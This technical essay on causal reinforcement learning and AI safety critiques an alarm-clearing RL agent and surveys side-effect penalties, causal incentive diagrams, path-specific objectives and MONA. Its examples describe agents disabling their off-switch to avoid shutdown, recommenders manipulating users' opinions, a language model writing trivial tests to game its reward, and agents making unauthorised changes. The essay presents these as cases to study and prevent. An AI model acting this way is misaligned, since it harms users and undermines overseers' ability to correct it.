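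FaultAlarmRL also meets the method's main requirement by design, since every alarm has an action that targets it. The experiment therefore does not test cases where the agent cannot act on some variables, or where one action changes several at once. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) offers eleven test environments for problems such as hidden common causes and spurious correlations. An environment with a hidden common cause would be a better test of the value of interventions. One of the survey's four algorithms, CausalPPO, appears to be unrelated to the Causal PPO tested here.

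### Comparisons that would isolate the contribution

Four additional agents would separate the possible explanations:

| Agent | What a comparison with Causal PPO would measure |
|---|---|
| PPO with a random mask of the same size, drawn from the active alarms | The value of the causal order, beyond having fewer actions |
| PPO with a mask from the correct graph, fixed from the start | The cost of errors in the learned graph |
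| PPO with a mask from observations alone, using as much data as Causal PPO | The value of learning from interventions |
| A fixed rule that clears the first active alarm in the correct causal order | The value of learning a policy at all |

For a fair test, the random mask has to draw from active alarms. If 50 alarms are on and the mask picks 8 of the 900 actions at random, there is a 63 per cent chance that all 8 target inactive alarms. Causal PPO would easily beat an agent using that mask even if the causal order were useless. Choosing 8 active alarms at random removes that advantage, so any remaining gap would have to come from the order.

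The experiment should test two versions of the mask learned from observations. The first would keep the original graph from 2,000 observations and never update it. If an agent with this mask matched Causal PPO, the rise in F1 from 0.638 to 0.841 would have made no practical difference to the policy. The second would use a graph learned from 200,000 steps of observation, which would show whether the improvement required interventions or just more data.

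The fixed rule matters because a narrow mask leaves the policy little to decide. If 50 alarms are on and the mask allows 8, the agent still has to choose among those 8, but almost any choice may work if they are all upstream alarms of similar importance. The causal graph alone would then be enough to solve the task, and an operator who already knew the graph would not need reinforcement learning.

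These tests should take little work, because the released package includes the simulator, both versions of PPO, and a switch for starting from a random graph. The instructions include no commands for the DQN and D3QN versions, so those results may be harder to reproduce.

*Science China Information Sciences* has accepted the paper, which Cai and colleagues revised in April 2025. The comparisons are still missing, and there seems to be no independent replication or later study that uses FaultAlarmRL. A replication could start with the random mask of active alarms, which needs no causal graph and tests the most likely alternative explanation.

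## Measuring and limiting what an agent changes

Cai and colleagues score their agent only on how quickly it clears alarms. On a real network, an operator would also want to know what else the agent changes and whether it gains anything from those changes. The operator could learn only part of this from treatment effects.

### What an agent can change, does change and gains by changing

Suppose the agent in the four-alarm network earns reward only for keeping C off. A technician is using D to trace a fault, so the agent should leave D alone. If nobody acts, C is on 37 per cent of the time. Two simple policies reduce this:

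| | Clear B whenever it is on | Clear A whenever it is on |
|---|---|---|
| How often C is on | 10% | 16% |
| Can the agent change D? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it change D? | No, D stays at 35% | Yes, D falls to 10% |
| Does changing D earn it reward? | No | No |

The agent that clears A silences the technician's alarm by accident, since D has no influence on C. The agent that clears B does not change A, even though changing A would also earn reward.

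The average treatment effect (ATE) of clearing A on D is −0.25 whichever policy the agent follows, so it measures what the agent can do with that one action. An ATE of zero wouldn't show that the agent can't change D, because another action might change it. The average treatment effect on the treated (ATT) is −0.50 for the agent that clears A whenever it is on, and undefined for the agent that never clears A. The first agent intervenes on half of all steps, so its policy changes D by −0.50 × 0.5 = −0.25 on average. Neither the ATE nor the ATT shows whether the agent benefits from changing D, because neither includes the reward.

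### Side-effect penalties as treatment effects

A designer can discourage accidental changes by charging the agent for them. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the reward at each step:

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

Here $s'_{t+1}$ is a baseline state, which serves as the control condition. The function $d$ measures how far the actual state deviates from the baseline, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty for that deviation. With a suitable $\beta$, an agent will walk round a vase rather than break it to save a few steps, but it will still break eggs to make an omelette.

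The designer doesn't have to list everything worth protecting. The penalty instead measures how many states the agent has put out of its own reach. The reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ is

$$R(x; y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\big]$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and the discount $\gamma_r$ is at most 1. If the agent is in state $x$ and the baseline state is $b$, relative reachability is the average loss over all $n$ states $y$:

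$$d(x; b) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{y} \max\big\{0,\; R(b; y) - R(x; y)\big\}$$

Ignoring the agent's position, a room with three vases has eight possible combinations of whole and broken vases, and the agent can reach all of them while every vase is whole. Breaking one vase leaves four within reach, so the relative reachability penalty is 0.5 when $\gamma_r = 1$. Breaking two raises it to 0.75, and breaking three to 0.875. A cruder penalty, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, is 1 in all three cases, so it gives an agent that has broken one vase no reason to spare the others. Relative reachability does give it a reason, but each broken vase adds half as much to the penalty as the one before, so breaking a tenth vase in a larger room adds only about 0.001.

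Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), uses a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_N$ that are separate from the agent's task:

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

$Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ is the return the agent could collect if it took action $a$ and then pursued $R_i$ as well as possible, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. Each difference is a treatment effect on the agent's future ability to pursue a goal, with $a$ as the treatment and inaction as the control. The agent then maximises

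$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\sum_i Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)}$$

The division removes the units of the auxiliary rewards. An action that destroys all ability to pursue them receives a penalty of exactly $\lambda$. Turner and colleagues generated the auxiliary rewards at random, and five were enough to prevent side effects in their tests. This suggests that many goals depend on the same features of the world, at least in small environments.

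### Choosing the baseline

The most obvious baseline, the agent's starting state, doesn't account for changes that happen without the agent. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' examples, a conveyor belt carries a plate of sushi to a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, the starting state can't be restored, so an agent with this baseline has a reason to take the sushi off the belt. In a telephone network, such an agent might stop an engineer from replacing an old device.

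The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. Penalizing differences from this baseline removes the agent's reason to block other people, but it can reward the agent for undoing its own good work. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 10 for repairing a link that would otherwise stay broken, and a penalty of 1 for each step on which the link differs from the baseline. With 20 steps left, an agent that leaves the link working gets a penalty of 20, for a total of −10. If it breaks the link again after one step, the penalty is only 1 and the total is 9.

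The stepwise inaction baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that step only. The repair then costs 1 once, and breaking the link again would cost another 1. Turner and colleagues tested these choices in small grid worlds:

| Version of AUP | Lets a pallet reach a person? | Leaves a rescued vase safe? | Leaves its off-switch working? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting-state baseline | No | Yes | No |
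| Inaction baseline | Yes | No | Yes |
| Stepwise inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stepwise, penalising only losses | Yes | Yes | No |

The last row shows why AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that disables its off-switch can achieve more than one that is switched off, so a penalty on losses alone would not apply to disabling the switch.

A penalty with a bad baseline can be worse than no penalty. In Krakovna and colleagues' tests, where 1 was the best possible score, an agent without a penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi world and 0.98 in a world where it had to rescue a vase from a belt. Relative reachability with the starting-state baseline scored 0 in the sushi world. With the inaction baseline and discounting, the same penalty scored 0 in the vase world, because the agent rescued the vase and then put it back on the belt. These early experiments showed which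 incentives each formula creates, but relied on a perfect model of what would happen if the agent did nothing.

The stepwise baseline can miss delayed effects, because doing nothing now leaves the agent free to act at the next step. Suppose an agent must disable its off-switch within two steps to avoid shutdown, and the only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step it stays on. With a discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch immediately is worth 250, and waiting one step before disabling it is worth 249. The penalty is therefore 1, whereas comparing with actual shutdown would give 250. Both papers correct this by simulating several steps of inaction after each option before comparing them.

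The stepwise baseline also doesn't reward an agent for reversing its own changes. An agent that takes a device offline for a repair is penalized for the change. Bringing the device back online is another departure from doing nothing, so a penalty on absolute change applies again. The inaction baseline would give the agent a reason to restore the device, through the same incentive that leads it to undo a rescue.

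Doing nothing can also be disastrous, which is why Corcoll and Vicente objected to using it as a control. Krakovna and colleagues describe a car on a winding road, where inaction at any moment leads to a crash. Spilling coffee in the car then incurs no penalty, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. A low penalty therefore doesn't indicate a good outcome. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that this literature uses the baseline as a reference for impact, not as a standard of performance.

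### What an average can hide

The Q-values in AUP are averages over possible outcomes, and the formula takes the absolute difference between them only after averaging. Suppose doing nothing keeps an auxiliary value at 10, while a risky restart either raises it to 20 or reduces it to 0, with equal probability. The average after the restart is also 10, so the penalty is zero. A penalty based on the state that actually results, as in Krakovna and colleagues' formula, would count a loss of 10 in half the cases.

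Averages over many devices or people can hide harm, as they did for the mismatch alarm. If half of all devices fail when the agent restarts them and half fail when it doesn't, restarts may do nothing, or they may break every device that would have survived and save every device that would have failed. Even a perfect randomised experiment cannot distinguish these cases unless the agent records something that separates the two groups, such as the devices' age.

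### Tests of penalties in 2025 and 2026

Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, tested an AUP-style penalty with the stepwise baseline, charging only for losses. Their agent crosses a small grid containing large vats, which it can smash to shorten its route. It earns 1 for reaching the goal and loses 0.01 per step. In some layouts a person is trapped in a vat, and smashing the vat frees them. The results are averages over six runs:

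| Layout | Measure | No penalty | Penalty | Penalty and a term for the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vat on the route, nobody inside | Vats left whole | 3.8% | 99.5% | 99.2% |
| Vat on the route, person inside | People freed | 98.7% | 0.3% | 99.8% |
| Vats in a C shape, nobody inside | Vats left whole | 49.9% | 66.6% | 66.6% |

The penalty worked almost perfectly when the vat was empty. When a person was inside, it stopped the agent from freeing them. Without the penalty, the agent had freed people, but only because their vat stood in its way. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) attributes the penalty's failure to AUP's formula, which protects the agent's own options but leaves out a trapped person's. Tong and colleagues added the person's options by applying the agent's learned values to the person's position. This suits a world where the agent has learned from experience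 that being stuck in a vat is bad, but it may work less well when a person's needs differ from the agent's.

Another difficulty is choosing the size of the penalty. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust it as the agent acts:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

Here $\ell_t$ is 1 if the last step caused harm and 0 otherwise, $\alpha$ is the acceptable rate of harm, and $\eta$ sets the speed of adjustment. The penalty rises after a harmful step and falls slightly after a harmless one. They compared this rule with a fixed penalty over five episodes of 1,000 steps, on a 10-by-12 grid where wildlife was dense in summer and sparse in winter. Both agents caused harm about equally often (on 22.5 per cent of steps with the fixed penalty and 22.9 per cent with the adjustable one), but the agent with the adjustable penalty earned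 a total reward of 70, compared with 62 for the other.

The gain is modest, and the count of harmful steps ignores how much harm each step did. In separate 70-step runs, the fixed-penalty agent did 88 units of harm in summer and 19 in winter, while the adjustable one did 61 and 55, a slightly larger total. The rule also needs someone to detect harm after each step, whereas part of AUP's appeal was that the designer didn't have to define harm.

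A penalty cannot replace the reward for the task either. *RLVP* (2026) describes an "inaction trap", in which an agent avoids penalties by doing nothing useful. In its experiments, task success fell to zero in every run that used a penalty without a reward for the outcome.

### Incentives in causal influence diagrams

Side-effect penalties apply to a change whether or not the agent benefits from it. To find out which changes benefit the agent, we can add its decision and its reward to the causal graph. The result is a causal influence diagram, which has decision nodes, utility nodes for what the agent maximises, and ordinary nodes for everything else.

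Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use these diagrams to define an instrumental control incentive. An agent has such an incentive on a variable $X$ if influencing $X$ is a means of changing its utility $U$. Formally, for some alternative action $a$ and every optimal policy $\pi^*$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_a} \mid o] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid o]$$

where $o$ is what the agent observes. $U_{X_a}$ is the utility if $X$ took the value it would have after action $a$, while the action's other effects stayed as they are under $\pi^*$. This is a natural indirect effect, the quantity that Herlau and Larsen use to rank variables.

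A diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if and only if it contains a path

$$\text{decision} \to \dots \to X \to \dots \to \text{utility}$$

The agent cannot change $X$ if no path leads from its decision to $X$, and changing $X$ cannot increase its utility if no path leads from $X$ to the utility. When a path runs from the decision through $X$ to the utility, some system with that diagram has an incentive to change $X$, but a particular system may not, because the effects along the path could be zero or cancel out. The diagram also doesn't show how strong the incentive is.

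For the agent rewarded for keeping C off, a path leads from clearing A through A and B to C. No path leads from D to C, so the agent has no incentive to control D, even if its policy cuts the time D is on from 35 to 10 per cent of steps. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if such a path passes through that outcome. This condition doesn't rule out any alarm in Cai and colleagues' simulation, because the reward counts all of them.

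Everitt and colleagues distinguish an incentive to control a variable from the value of control, which is what an agent would gain if it could set the variable directly. A network operator would gain by stopping the rain, but has no incentive to control it because none of the operator's actions affect the rain.

The main example is a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The posts influence the user's opinions, and the opinions influence later clicks, so the system has an incentive to change opinions in ways that make clicks more likely. The designers can remove that incentive by rewarding the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences. The system then still earns reward for showing posts the user likes, but not for changing what the user likes. This fails if the model's predictions already include the influence of earlier posts.

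### Removing the reward for acting through a variable

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turn this remedy into a general training method. They divide the state into an ordinary part $S$ and a "delicate" part $Z$, such as a person's political beliefs, for which it is hard to write a good reward and easy to do harm by deliberate manipulation. The agent then maximises

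$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\, Z_{\bar a},\, a}$$

This is the return from taking action $a$ and then following policy $\pi$, calculated as if $Z$ had developed as it would after a default action $\bar a$. The calculation therefore excludes any reward the agent would gain by changing $Z$.

In one example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person beside a river is blocking it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. An agent with the path-specific objective calculates its return as if the person were still blocking the short way. Pushing them gains nothing in that calculation, so the agent takes the long way.

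If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short route. When Farquhar and colleagues made the agent move at random a tenth of the time, it sometimes pushed the person by accident and then used the gap. Its average return was 1.43.

The objective removes the reward for pushing people but doesn't penalize it. An agent would still knock someone over if its best route happened to involve doing so. The method is therefore safe only if $Z$ is "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. A side-effect penalty, by contrast, discourages accidental changes but permits a deliberate one if the reward is large enough.

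Farquhar and colleagues' second experiment tested a case without stability. They simulated a recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users grew more interested in whatever they saw. Across 100 runs, path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy. The drift did not stop, because even random recommendations changed what users liked.

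The method also needs a causal graph and a defensible choice of what counts as delicate. Even with the right graph, experiments cannot measure the objective beyond a single step. Suppose an action changes $S$, which then affects both the reward and $Z$. The calculation uses the new value of $S$ for its effect on the reward and the default value for its effect on $Z$. No real trial can give $S$ both values at once, so the designer needs a simulator or further assumptions.

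A more recent method applies the path condition to language models. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) train an agent to maximise only the reward for its current step, which includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later, so the agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. They tested this on a model that writes tests for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. Over ten runs, ordinary reinforcement learning led the model to write correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all have the same answer. The model trained with MONA earned less of the reward used in ordinary training but did better on hidden, high-quality tests.

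MONA stops training from rewarding this kind of plan, but the model may still be able to carry one out. MONA also leaves an incentive to impress the overseer. If the overseer's approval depends on what the action led to, the action can again affect its reward through later states, and the problem can return.

### What a mask leaves open

A causal mask restricts which variables the agent acts on directly, but a permitted action can still affect every descendant of its target. If the mask allows the agent to clear only A, the agent can still change its descendants B, C and D. To protect D, the mask would have to remove the actions on D and on all its ancestors.

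Cai and colleagues' mask tends to do the opposite, because it keeps the alarms that come first in the causal order. In their simulated network, an alarm type has seven descendants on average, and HARD_BAD has 17. Suppose A and B are both on in the four-alarm network and the mask allows only one action. The agent has to clear A, which cuts the chance of the technician's alarm, D, from 60 to 10 per cent, while B can still trigger C. Without the mask, the agent could clear B without changing the chance of D.

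The mask doesn't remove incentives either. Even if it blocks direct action on B, clearing A still affects C through B, so an agent rewarded for preventing C gains by influencing B.

The estimated effects themselves could provide a more precise restriction. For a set $P$ of protected variables, the designer could subtract

$$\beta \sum_{j \in P} \big|\hat{\tau}_{i \to j}(s)\big|$$

from the reward for acting on variable $i$, where $\hat{\tau}_{i \to j}(s)$ is the estimated effect on variable $j$ in state $s$. With D protected, clearing an active A would cost $0.5\beta$ and clearing B would cost nothing. This uses numbers that a causal agent already estimates, though it needs a horizon long enough to catch distant descendants, and positive and negative effects can still cancel within each average.

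No such penalty can protect a variable that is missing from the model. If restarting a device cuts off phone calls and the state doesn't record calls, the table of effects has no column for calls. Relative reachability and AUP have the same limitation because they compare states as the agent represents them. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) argues that this need to observe the state limits impact measures to simple settings such as grid worlds.

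For agents based on language models, researchers have mostly looked for side effects when evaluating a finished agent, as *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 frontier models on 201 office tasks and counted changes that the user had not authorised. These occurred in 15.2 per cent of all runs and 12.8 per cent of the runs that achieved the goal. Ambiguous instructions made them more likely, but the rate was still 8.4 per cent on tasks with hidden traps and no ambiguity. The test uses the changes the user permitted as its control, so it does not need to establish what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. However, someone must define the permitted changes for every task, and the record of the state must be complete enough to reveal any others.
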